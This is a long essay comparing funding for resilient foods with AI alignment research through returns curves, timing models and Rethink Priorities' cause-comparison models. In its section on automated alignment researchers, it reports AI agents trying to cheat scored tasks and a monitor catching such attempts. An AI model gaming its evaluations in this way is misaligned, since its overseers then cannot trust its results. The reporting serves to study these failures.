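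The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that few problems are more than ten times harder or easier than a typical one, which it assumes has a 10% chance of being solved per doubling of resources. A problem ten times harder would need a thousandfold increase in resources to reach that 10%, and a problem ten times easier would be solved by the next doubling. Food's 4.5% and alignment's 3% are both well within this range. Funding differs much more, since the model assumes $3 billion for alignment research, over 3,000 times food's total in 2022.

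The lead at any level of funding is:

6 × ($100 million ÷ food total) × (alignment total ÷ $3 billion)

If funding for alignment research stays at $3 billion, food preparation loses its lead in cost-effectiveness when total spending on it reaches $600 million. With logarithmic returns, food preparation would by then prevent about 42% of the loss from a nuclear war, up from 30% at $100 million.

Denkenberger and colleagues forecast that total spending on alignment research would reach $3 billion. By 2022, donors had pledged over $1 billion but were spending only about $10 million a year. The forecast also matches the model's 500 researchers at $6 million each. If the total reaches $10 billion instead, the next dollar of alignment research buys 30% as much (5.7 basis points per billion dollars instead of 19), and food resilience remains more cost-effective until total spending on it reaches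 $2 billion.

| Food total | Food's lead if alignment totals $3 billion | Food's lead if alignment totals $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 60 | 200 |
| $100 million | 6 | 20 |
| $600 million | 1 | 3.3 |
| $2 billion | 0.3 | 1 |

The $600 million figure depends on the published ratios. The S model's average inputs give food a larger lead, about 42 to 1 at the 100 millionth dollar, which moves parity to about $4.2 billion. In the E model, the published 4-to-1 lead implies parity at $400 million. But Sandberg's programme costs only $40 million, and Denkenberger and colleagues value its last dollar at a quarter of the average, which matches a logarithmic curve at that level of spending. If the 4-to-1 lead applies at $40 million, parity comes at $160 million.

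The comparison also uses past spending for resilient foods but projected total spending for alignment. If governments will spend $50 million on resilient foods whatever donors do, an extra dollar today adds to a total of about $50 million, and its advantage over a dollar for alignment is a factor of 12 instead of 400.

Companies that grow mushrooms or use natural gas to feed bacteria have already done some of the programme's work. Denkenberger and colleagues think this could easily have saved it tens of millions of dollars. Counting $30 million of the programme's budget as already spent would reduce the next dollar's lead over AI alignment research to a factor of about 20. They argue that some of the best steps are still undone and cost very little, such as preparing to reach national leaders through the news and social media after a catastrophe.

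### If returns fall faster or slower

Alex Bates, who reviewed the resilient-food paper for The Unjournal, was surprised that it tested no other curve, since so much of the result depends on this one. Constant-elasticity curves allow a rough test. On these curves, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ (total spent)^η, where the exponent η (eta) sets how quickly returns fall. At η = 0 every dollar is worth the same, and η = 1 is the logarithmic case.

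Only the shape of the returns curve changes in the table. Food's average lead over alignment across $100 million of spending stays at the published 20, and alignment stays at the $3 billion margin.

| η | Lead for the next dollar at $1 million | Lead at $100 million | Food total at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 0.5 | 110 | 11 | $12 billion |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 430 | 4.3 | $430 million |
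| 1.5 | 1,100 | 1.1 | $107 million |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.2 | $45 million |

(The logarithmic row differs from the published 400 and 6 probably because the published ratios are rounded.)

On every curve, the next dollar is better spent on food resilience than on alignment research. Whether this is still true for the last part of the food programme depends on η. At η = 2, alignment research becomes the better use of money before the programme is half funded. We can't settle this from the survey answers, because they give only one point on the curve.

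Economists estimate such curves from data. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of their methods, describes one approach that divides the growth rate of research output by the growth rate of research inputs. If output grows half as fast as inputs, η is 0.5. The difficulty is measuring output. Economists often use patents or productivity, but there is no obvious equivalent for a food plan that no country has yet needed.

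### Is half a food programme worth anything?

Bates also objected that a smooth curve doesn't fit the model's logic. If the money pays to invent a food, it achieves nothing until spending reaches about $86 million, when the invention is complete and delivers its whole value. The 400-to-1 lead for the next dollar would then be meaningless. A donor who funded the whole invention would still get the average lead of 20-to-1, but one who gave $10 million and stopped would have wasted it.

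Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the programme has separate steps, and that some early ones cost little and raise the chance of success. They cited the previous year's progress in working out which foods could feed the most people at the lowest cost.

Denkenberger and Pearce's 2016 estimates for each step partly support this. At the midpoints of their ranges, each $10 million spent on plans adds 5.8 percentage points to the chance of feeding everyone, compared with 2.0 points for research and 4.0 for development outside the laboratory. Early planning gives the highest return, as the reply claims, but returns then fall for research and rise again for development. Bates could fairly object that these estimates are guesses by two of the paper's authors.

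The same estimates cast doubt on the $600 million parity figure. At the midpoints, the steps up to development cost about $70 million in total. The next step, training people around the world, costs at least $10 billion, and the programme lists nothing in between. Food could keep its lead up to $600 million only if someone found another $500 million of useful projects.

A project that needs a minimum amount of funding to succeed can still have logarithmic expected returns if nobody knows what that amount is. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* therefore called the logarithmic curve an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem. The commenter's counterexample was a COVID-19 vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million clearly would not vaccinate the world, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion might. The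 cost of a pilot plant is also roughly known, so ignorance is a weaker reason to assume a smooth curve for food production than for alignment research.

Returns can also rise while a field is young. Another commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation to fund. They suspected that neglect is often a sign of a hidden obstacle, such as rules against foreign funding. Early donors in such a field have to pay for hiring and management before they get any results.

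Even so, an early grant can be cost-effective if it attracts later money. Suppose the $86 million food programme is worthless until complete, and a $5 million study raises the chance that a government pays for the rest by 10 percentage points. The study costs 6% of the programme's budget and adds, in expectation, 10% of the completed programme's value, so each donated dollar does 1.7 times as much good as the programme's average dollar.

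### The money now available

The 2022 totals are out of date. The largest potential new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It made grants of about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has since committed $1 billion over eight months and already paid several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing. The $1 billion covers all its programmes, including medical research.

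Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in June 2026 the foundation was completing more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. The programme covers four areas, none of which is food: defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models, which includes alignment research. The grants therefore count partly as resilience spending and partly as alignment spending.

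Giving a quarter of the $130 million to alignment research would raise a $3 billion total by about 1% and hardly change the value of the next dollar. The foundation's longer-term plans could have a much larger effect, because it expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research together. If a tenth of that went to alignment, the total would rise from $3 billion to $5.5 billion. The next dollar would then remove about 10 basis points per billion instead of 19, and parity for food would move from $600 million to $1.1 billion.

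Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both alignment research and pandemic defences. If the alignment field has spent $3 billion in total, an extra $100 million from such a funder would lower the value of the next alignment dollar by 3%. The same gift to a resilience field that had spent $100 million would halve the value of the next dollar there.

Spending inside AI companies is harder to count. Zaremba writes that they invest substantially in model safety but gives no amount. If companies employed 1,000 researchers for this work at $500,000 a year each, they would spend $500 million a year and reach the model's $3 billion in six years, excluding computing power. A total of $10 billion is therefore plausible, although some of this work mainly improves products and may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

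Large funding announcements can also overstate how far a field has moved along its curve of diminishing returns. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment in September 2026 to protect essential services from cyberattack. The commitment consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's models, training, technical support and partnerships. Access that a hospital would never have bought at full price should count for less than its list price.

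### Dividing a budget

Returns fall in both fields, so a large funder should not give everything to the one with the better average. Moving money from alignment to food helps as long as the next dollar does more good in food, and the split is best when the next dollar does equal good in both. With logarithmic returns, this happens when each field's total funding is proportional to its k. On the published S model ratios, alignment should end up with five times as much money as food, even though food's average return over its first $100 million is twenty times better.

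The table shows how many basis points a new budget would cut from existential risk, starting from $1 million already spent on food resilience and $3 billion on alignment. By its estimates, the next dollar spent on alignment would reduce risk at a rate of 19 basis points per billion dollars, and the 100 millionth dollar spent on food resilience would reduce it six times as much.

| New budget | All to food | All to alignment | Best split | Food's share of the best split |
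|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 53 | 2 | 53 | 100% |
| $1 billion | 79 | 16 | 80 | 67% |
| $10 billion | 105 | 84 | 161 | 22% |

Splitting $1 billion between food and alignment does barely more good than giving it all to food, because the first two thirds goes to food either way and does over 90% of the good. At $10 billion, the split does about 50% more good than food alone and nearly twice as much as alignment alone. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model also includes diminishing returns, with a separate curve for each fund.

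A small donor does best by giving everything to whichever field other funders have left furthest below its proper share, because a gift of, say, $1 million does not noticeably change the value of the next dollar in a field with hundreds of millions.

Denkenberger and colleagues cite a related argument for dividing money among three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads, and helping survivors recover. A catastrophe becomes existential only if all three fail. Suppose each layer's chance of failure is inversely proportional to the money spent on it. Compared with spending $1 million on each layer, splitting $9 million equally cuts the combined chance of failure by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), while spending $7 million on one layer and $1 million on each of the others cuts it by a factor of 7. Equal funding is best only if money works equally well in every layer.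 But the United States alone budgeted about $2 billion for nuclear non-proliferation in 2021, over 2,000 times what anyone had ever spent directly on resilient foods, so more money should still go to resilience even if it worked much less well than prevention.

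## When to spend on each

One reason to spend early is that a war or famine could come at any time. Pilot plants also take years to build, and a young field grows from the first few people who join it. But later donors will understand the problem better, invested money grows in the meantime, and research may become cheaper.

### Early and late work on AI

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives nearsightedness as the main reason to delay. People who work on a danger decades ahead may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later. Other work is worth more early, such as choosing which problems to pursue, training people and recruiting. An hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work. Research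 in which each step depends on the one before also needs an early start, though Ord was least sure of this.

If the tenfold gain builds up evenly over 25 years, it comes to 9.6% a year. If invested money also earns 3% a year, waiting a year makes each research dollar about 13% more effective. By this rough calculation, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance that AI arrives is below about 11%. Ord relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, which implies a chance of 2% or 3% a year, so waiting was clearly better. Waiting is clearly worse for someone who accepts even the low end of the AI Futures Project's current range, a 35% chance of expert-level AI before 2028.

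Ord's view now lies between these. *Broad timelines* (Ord 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world and a 1 in 5 chance that it comes within five years, or about 4% a year. Nearsightedness matters less than it did in 2014, because researchers can now experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. If waiting a year improved the choice of research by only 1%, the threshold would fall to about 4%, and a donor who shares Ord's forecast would have no strong reason to wait or to hurry.

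The essay also defends slow projects. A book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI comes first. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may be neglecting such projects. A commenter disagreed, putting the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50%, which would leave the book about half its expected value. The commenter also expected work aimed at an early arrival to remain more useful if AI came late than work aimed at a late arrival would if AI came early.

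Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of the early-AI work is:

(p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as one on later AI. Early AI was less likely, but far fewer people would have had time to prepare for it.

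This version assumes that today's work attracts no further work. In an alternative version, both fields grow exponentially from the work already done. The ratio of past work, 3, then replaces the last two terms, giving 0.66, which favours preparing for late AI. The individual estimates varied so widely that the extremes of their ranges put the first version's answer anywhere from 0.12 to 150.

The first period in this comparison ends in 2035. If someone now thinks the two periods are equally likely and changes nothing else, the first version gives 15 and the alternative gives 3, so preparing for early AI comes out ahead in both.

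### A spending schedule for AI safety

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculate how much of its money a single funder should spend each year. The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers, and invests whatever it doesn't spend.

| Symbol | Meaning | Cook's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| M | Money available | $4 billion at the start |
| r | Growth of invested money | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% |
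| x_R, x_I | Yearly spending on research and on influence | Chosen by the model |
| R | Stock of useful research and researchers | Decays at 3% a year |
| I | Stock of influence over developers | Decays at 25% a year |
| c | Influence bought per dollar, compared with 2015 | 0.6 in 2022, falling towards 0.02 |

With these estimates, the stocks change each year as follows:

dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

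dI/dt = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25I

The exponents on spending represent diminishing returns within a year, so doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research. The I^0.3 term means that existing influence makes further influence cheaper. (The general model has a similar term for research, which Cook's estimates switch off.)

Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S, in which neither can fully replace the other. If AI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), where l and S₀ express how hard the problem is. The model weights this chance by the probability that AI arrives in that year, discounts it by 2% a year for other disasters, and looks for the spending schedule with the highest total. These are the recommended average rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money:

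| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Actual spending was at most 3%. In every case, the funder divides its money about equally between research and influence. If the problem is hard and AI is far off, the funder saves until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve, but if AI is near, saving is pointless.

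A later version draws nearly all the inputs from ranges, and its recommended spending rates are less extreme. The best fixed rate is 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan is about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

The model's inputs are weak. Cook spent "at least five minutes" on each estimate and sometimes no more. The growth rate is based on the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, and more than half of the 2022 total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. Without his fortune, the past growth rate falls from 21% a year to 6% or 7%. Slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate, though in Cook and Corlouer's tests the recommended rate stayed above the actual one. They think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research funded by anyone else.

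Extra money also helps far more in this model than in the Oxford one. Increasing the starting sum by 10%, or $400 million, raises the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. That is about 375 basis points per billion dollars, compared with 19 in the Oxford model. Part of the gap arises because Cook puts the chance of success at only 10% if AI had arrived in 2022, which leaves much more risk to remove.

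Some current forecasts are shorter than the shortest timeline in the model, which has a 25% chance of AI by 2027 and a median of 2030. Ignoring growth, a funder that spends 12% a year still has 77% of its money after two years, and one that spends 35% a year has 42%. If AI arrives then, the remaining money is wasted. But spending it all at once would also waste much of it, because with the exponent of 0.3, a budget spread evenly over five years produces about three times as much research as the same budget spent in one.

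### Finishing resilience projects sooner

A food plan protects nobody until it is ready. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that being prepared a year sooner would gain, on average, 0.2% of far-future potential in the S model (range 0.001% to 0.6%) and 0.008% in the E model (range 0.0038% to 0.02%), but these estimates are very uncertain. The S model's average is one year's share of the programme's total benefit, with about 0.07% coming from preparing for nuclear war and 0.11% from preparing for smaller food shortfalls.

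These averages equal 20 and 0.8 basis points. At 19 basis points per billion dollars, alignment research would need about $1 billion to match the benefit of speeding up the programme by a year in the S model, and $42 million in the E model. By that standard, finishing a year sooner is worth about ten times the programme's total cost using the survey's inputs, and about the total cost using Sandberg's.

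Finishing a plan a year earlier adds a year of coverage only if the plan doesn't also lapse a year earlier. A plan that lasts exactly 20 years covers 20 years whenever it starts, so somebody has to keep paying to maintain it to gain the extra year. The arrival of AI strengthens the case for speed because it may end the plan's usefulness on a date that doesn't depend on when the plan was finished.

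Denkenberger and colleagues conclude that donors should spend most of the $100 million within a few years, then spend a smaller amount to maintain readiness. They think the field can use the money quickly because the experts already exist. Biofuel engineers, for example, know how to turn plant fibre into sugar, and a funder could invite them to apply for grants.

Lead times differ greatly between projects. Food storage is the slowest. If the world set aside a tenth of every harvest, it would take fifty years to store five years' food, and each of those years would have the same 10% shortfall that the programme is meant to guard against. A large stockpile of respirators might take only one or two years, including the time a government needs to approve the money, because factories already make them. A pilot plant needs a design, permits, construction and trial runs, so it might take three to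 five years. The estimates for respirators and the pilot plant are rough guesses.

Converting a factory takes time to plan and time to carry out. Engineers might need a year or two to write and test a plan for converting a fish-feed plant to make human food. The conversion itself happens after the catastrophe, when the world has only about half a year's food. If a good plan cut the conversion from twelve months to six, the plant would start production as food stocks ran out instead of half a year later.

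### Three arrival dates

Suppose a food programme takes four years to complete and then protects people until AI arrives, while alignment research takes three years to reach the developers who need it and is useless if AI arrives sooner. (*A genealogy of AI safety*, which catalogues 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, reports that money and research attention tend to follow one another by years, so some delay is normal.) The table uses the models' average inputs, in basis points per billion dollars, and holds the risk from AI constant.

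| AI arrives in | Years of food protection | Food, S model | Food, E model | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 1 | 190 | 17 | 19 |
| 15 years | 11 | 2,000 | 190 | 19 |

If the three dates are equally likely, food averages 740 in the S model and 69 in the E model, compared with 13 for alignment research. Denkenberger and colleagues published average ratios in food's favor of 20 to 1 in the S model, assuming 20 years of protection, and 10 to 1 in the E model, assuming 75 years. Adjusting for the three arrival dates lowers these ratios to 6 to 1 in the S model and 0.8 to 1 in the E model, where food falls slightly behind alignment research. More than 90% of food's value comes from the case in which AI arrives in 15 years.

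Finishing the food programme in two years instead of four adds two years of protection in both later cases and raises its average value by a third. Alignment research gains nothing if developers adopt it after two and a half years instead of three. But if they adopt it in under two years, it is ready even for the earliest arrival, and its average value rises by half.

By contrast, a one-year delay reduces the food programme's value by a sixth but doesn't reduce the value of the alignment research in this example, because the research would still be ready before year five. But a real donor doesn't know the dates, so every year of delay carries some risk of missing the deadline.

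### When AI systems do the research

None of the older timing models fully accounts for AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

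At the Center for AI Safety's figure of $500,000 a year, a talented scientist costs about $250 an hour, so the agents cost roughly a tenth as much. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), the technical report on the test, says that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

Ordinary research today is worse value if labour will be cheaper later. If the field spends $1 billion now and $2 billion later, when each dollar buys ten times as much work, the total is $21 billion worth of work at today's prices instead of $3 billion. With logarithmic returns, the value of additional ordinary research today falls from 19 to 2.7 basis points per billion dollars, while money saved for later is worth 27 basis points per billion.

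A project today that makes all the later research 1% more effective, however, adds as much as $200 million of ordinary research today. If it cost $20 million, it would be worth 27 basis points per billion, the same as saving the money. A cheaper project with the same effect would be worth more per billion. The obvious candidates are ways to direct and check AI researchers.

The experiments show why checking matters. Anthropic's agents tried to cheat even in a simple task with an objective score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose that answer and ignore its teacher. The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics problems and, less well, on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full production system. Anthropic expects that evaluating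 ideas could become a greater bottleneck than producing them.

A larger study in August had more success with a production model. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Claude also found improvements for all ten alignment failures in the study, such as deception and flattery. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

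However, these were problems that a benchmark could score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper, warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Claude outscored the 28 human researchers, but they had at most eight hours each and could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating the hard-to-supervise part of alignment research could cause a catastrophe even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. People have to judge whether test results on today's models are evidence about a more powerful one, and they often make systematic errors on such questions. Training the AI systems that do the research to win human approval would leave mainly the mistakes that people fail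 to notice. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment developers might release a dangerous system first.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. If three independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three miss the system when it is false, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect more of these shared errors in AI-generated research, because copies of the same model have the same training. They see no ready solution, which is a reason to fund work on the problem before developers rely on AI to do research.

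Funders could still save some money to spend on cheap AI labour. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that people who can start work on AI takeover risk immediately should focus on scenarios where AI research is fully automated early, while money probably achieves more in scenarios where this happens around 2035. The later date would give funders more time to find good projects, and possibly a longer period to hire controllable AI systems as researchers. Forethought presents this as a rough note and has limited confidence in it.

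*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls for much faster spending, between $1 billion and $50 billion a year across the field for the next two or three years. A funder would start with a grant of about $5 million and increase it to $14 million and then $108 million if results kept improving with the amount spent. The post concedes that projects might raise their scores without making AI safer, and proposes stopping any that do. At the Oxford model's rate, the $108 million grant would have to reduce existential risk by about 2 basis points to match ordinary alignment research, and there is no way to convert existing test scores into a reduction in existential risk.

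## Models that compare many causes at once

Rethink Priorities has built two models for donors who are also considering causes beyond alignment research and resilience, such as protecting children from malaria or improving the lives of farmed animals. The 2023 model simulates individual projects and estimates the healthy years of life each one gains per $1,000. The 2026 model divides a budget among eight charitable funds. None of the eight specialises in resilient foods, so the closest the model comes to comparing resilience with alignment is comparing a biosecurity fund with an AI safety fund.

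### One project in the 2023 model

For an existential-risk project, the 2023 model takes as inputs the chance that the project does nothing, the chance that any effect is good or harmful, the share of the yearly risk it removes or adds, how long the change lasts, and the size of the future. Rethink Priorities assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades, not permanently.

A hypothetical small project on AI misalignment has a 97.3% chance of changing nothing. If it changes something, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it. The project therefore has a 1.89% chance of helping and a 0.81% chance of doing harm. If the help and the harm are equally large, subtracting the chance of harm from the chance of helping leaves 1.08%, so the possibility of harm reduces the project's expected value by about 43%.

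The other inputs in this example are invented. Suppose the project costs $10 million, the risk of extinction from AI is 2% while the effect lasts, and success would remove a hundredth of that risk, or 2 basis points. The expected gain is:

0.0108 × 2 basis points ÷ $10 million ≈ 2.2 basis points per billion dollars

By default, the model covers only 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. A population of ten billion would live 10¹³ life-years in that time, and the project gains each life-year for about 46 cents if no other danger threatens humanity.

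Users can also assume that humanity spreads beyond the solar system at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume then grows with the cube of time, and the total number of life-years with the fourth power. Doubling the speed multiplies the value of the future by 8, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16. Rethink Priorities found that these two inputs mattered most, though nobody has a good way to estimate either.

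The example also helps explain why the model's average changed sign from one run of 150,000 draws to the next. The project prevents extinction in about four draws per million and causes it in fewer than two. A run of 150,000 draws therefore contains, on average, less than one draw in which the project prevents or causes extinction. About half the runs would show no net effect, and about one in eight would show net harm. A billion draws would contain roughly 3,800 extinctions prevented and 1,600 caused, which is enough for a stable average.

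Taking more random draws cannot correct a model that omits a link between its inputs. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a link between the chance that a project backfires and how fast humanity could settle space. Suppose a project's effect would gain or lose 1,000 units in a fast-spreading future and 1 unit in a slow one, and both futures are equally likely. If the effect is 70% likely to be good in either future, its expected value is about +200 units. If it is always good in the slow future but only 40% likely to be good in the fast one, the average chance is still 70%, but the expected value is about −100 units.

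### How the 2026 model scores a fund

The 2026 model starts with a distribution of cost-effectiveness for each fund, generated by thousands to millions of simulations. Three funds address global catastrophes: Sentinel Bio, Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Longview's Frontier AI Fund. The others work on global health or animal welfare. Rethink Priorities measures each group's effects in its own units, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering, and divides those effects into six periods, the last of which begins 500 years from now.

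The model then scores each fund under 14 worldviews. A worldview is a set of answers to questions such as how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a person's, whether effects in the distant future count, and how to treat risk. For each kind of effect, the calculation is:

score = moral weight × sum over periods of (effect in the period × weight of the period)

Rethink Priorities assigns each worldview a credence, which is the probability that the worldview is right. Five worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, ignore everything more than 100 years ahead. For the rest, Rethink Priorities concedes that even a small weight on the last period makes the far future dominate the score. The model mostly assumes the time of perils hypothesis is true, an assumption that makes preventing extinction now more valuable.

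Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* includes a worked example that uses data from 31 March 2026. The example's worldview counts only people and gives effects after 500 years a tenth of the weight of effects today. The two middle columns here add the result of cutting the value of all non-AI work.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | After a 40% cut | After a 90% cut | Upside-sceptical score |
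|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | 6.7 × 10³⁰ | 1.12 × 10³⁰ | −5.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | 6.7 × 10³⁰ | 1.11 × 10³⁰ | −5.2 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.7 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 19,796 |

A risk-neutral donor uses the average of all the simulations. An upside-sceptical donor distrusts the highest results, partly because extreme estimates are often too high. The upside-sceptical profile gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile, 1% of normal weight to those at the 99th, and none to those above the 99.9th.

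The small misalignment project shows how this weighting can turn a score negative. The profile removes almost all the weight from the project's good results, which all lie in the top 1.89% of draws, but keeps full weight on its bad results, which lie at the bottom. The net figure therefore falls from +1.08% to about −0.8%, even though the project's estimated outcomes are unchanged.

The AI fund's two scores imply that its average is a small difference between two large numbers. Its best simulations contribute roughly +2.8 × 10³¹, and the rest contribute a net harm of about 2.7 × 10³¹. If that harm were 10% smaller, the average would more than triple, and if it were about 4% larger, the average would be negative. The AI fund's best simulations contribute more than biosecurity's do, so its score is a tenth of biosecurity's mainly because of the harm in its other simulations.

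### Combining worldviews

Rethink Priorities' worked examples show how much the method of combining worldviews matters. Suppose a donor has $10 million, 80% credence in the upside-sceptical view and 20% in the risk-neutral one. If the donor splits the money between the views in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor instead averages the scores, weighted by credence, and funds the highest, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million, because a fifth of its risk-neutral score of 10³¹ is far more than any score GiveWell can get.

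Averaging the scores is much worse for the AI fund. A donor would need about 96% credence in risk neutrality before the fund's average score became positive, compared with about 4% for biosecurity.

Another method, Nash bargaining, treats the worldviews as parties negotiating over the budget. It selects the split that maximizes the product of their gains, giving more weight to worldviews with higher credence. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by a trillion doesn't change the result, so a worldview doesn't get most of the budget just because it counts more future people.

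The model used nine such methods at launch and now uses six. Each method allocates the whole budget in $2 million steps. Rethink Priorities then takes a weighted average of the six allocations. A fund that most worldviews rank low can therefore still receive money if some worldview or method strongly favours it.

### The split among AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk

The split published with the fund's launch assumes a budget of $200 million. Rethink Priorities last revised the split on 18 May 2026. According to a reader of the launch post, 46% goes to animal welfare and the remaining 54% to global health, AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk.

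Rethink Priorities is less confident in the division among the three catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the split, because it depends on how much of the total existential risk comes from each danger. In the March data, biosecurity's risk-neutral score is only 1% higher than the nuclear fund's, so a small change in either risk estimate could reverse their order. In the worked example for a risk-neutral donor with $100 million, biosecurity gets 60%, nuclear risk 40% and AI nothing. The AI fund would receive money only after diminishing returns had cut the other two scores by about 90%.

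The actual sums are still small. According to Rethink Priorities, the fund's first distribution totaled a little over $700,000 across all causes.

One reader worried that researchers with backgrounds in animal welfare and catastrophic risk had made too many of the model's judgement calls. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, is unbiased on this question, and that publishing the assumptions lets others challenge them. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from Longview, which runs both the AI fund and the nuclear fund, but says Longview had no part in choosing the funds.

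### The adjustment for AI

At launch, the 2026 model cut the value of all non-AI work by 40% because advanced AI might make that work less useful. The figure came from Davis's own judgement and informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. Rethink Priorities called it an approximation and hoped to replace it with an estimate from a formal survey or a structured panel of experts.

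If the 40% cut applied to Denkenberger and colleagues' published averages, resilient foods would be 12 times as cost-effective as alignment research in the S model, down from 20, and 6 times as cost-effective in the E model, down from 10. A 90% cut would lower these ratios to 2 and 1.

In the 2026 model, however, raising the cut to 90% sends little more money to AI and reduces the total for catastrophic risks. The scores partly explain this. For a risk-neutral donor, a 90% cut only brings biosecurity and nuclear risk down to about the level of AI. For an upside-sceptical donor, the AI fund's score is negative, so even a tenth of GiveWell's score is better. Where the AI fund does score highest, diminishing returns limit how much it can gain.

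Rethink Priorities thinks the total for catastrophic risks falls because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear risk. This can't fully explain the fall, since the cut applies equally to health and animal charities and leaves the order of the non-AI funds unchanged. The methods for combining worldviews probably explain the rest.

A single cut also treats lasting and short-lived benefits alike. If AI ends a project's usefulness at a constant yearly rate, no single rate produces a 40% loss for every project. The rate would have to be 1.5% a year for a food plan that would last 75 years, 5.6% for one that would last 20 years, and about 38% for a health programme whose benefits arrive over three years.

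The current version instead gives each fund its own multiplier, which Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* describes as a fixed input that doesn't vary between worldviews. A multiplier of 0.6 has the same effect as the old 40% cut. A multiplier above 1 means that AI is expected to make the fund's work more valuable, for example by speeding up research. The model now accounts separately for the chance that extinction ends a project's benefits early, so anyone who carries over the old cut as a multiplier of 0.6 may count that risk twice.

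Protective equipment is a good candidate for a higher multiplier. In the discussion of the launch, Rethink Priorities pointed out that some AI catastrophes would involve biological weapons, so making equipment more widely available also reduces AI risk. Suppose respirators would prevent 10 units of harm from pandemics if AI changed nothing. A 40% cut leaves 6 units. If the same respirators also prevent 3 units of harm from pandemics started by an AI system, the right multiplier is 0.9, and if they prevent 5, it is 1.1. The extra units count only if the AI system has no other way to do the same damage.

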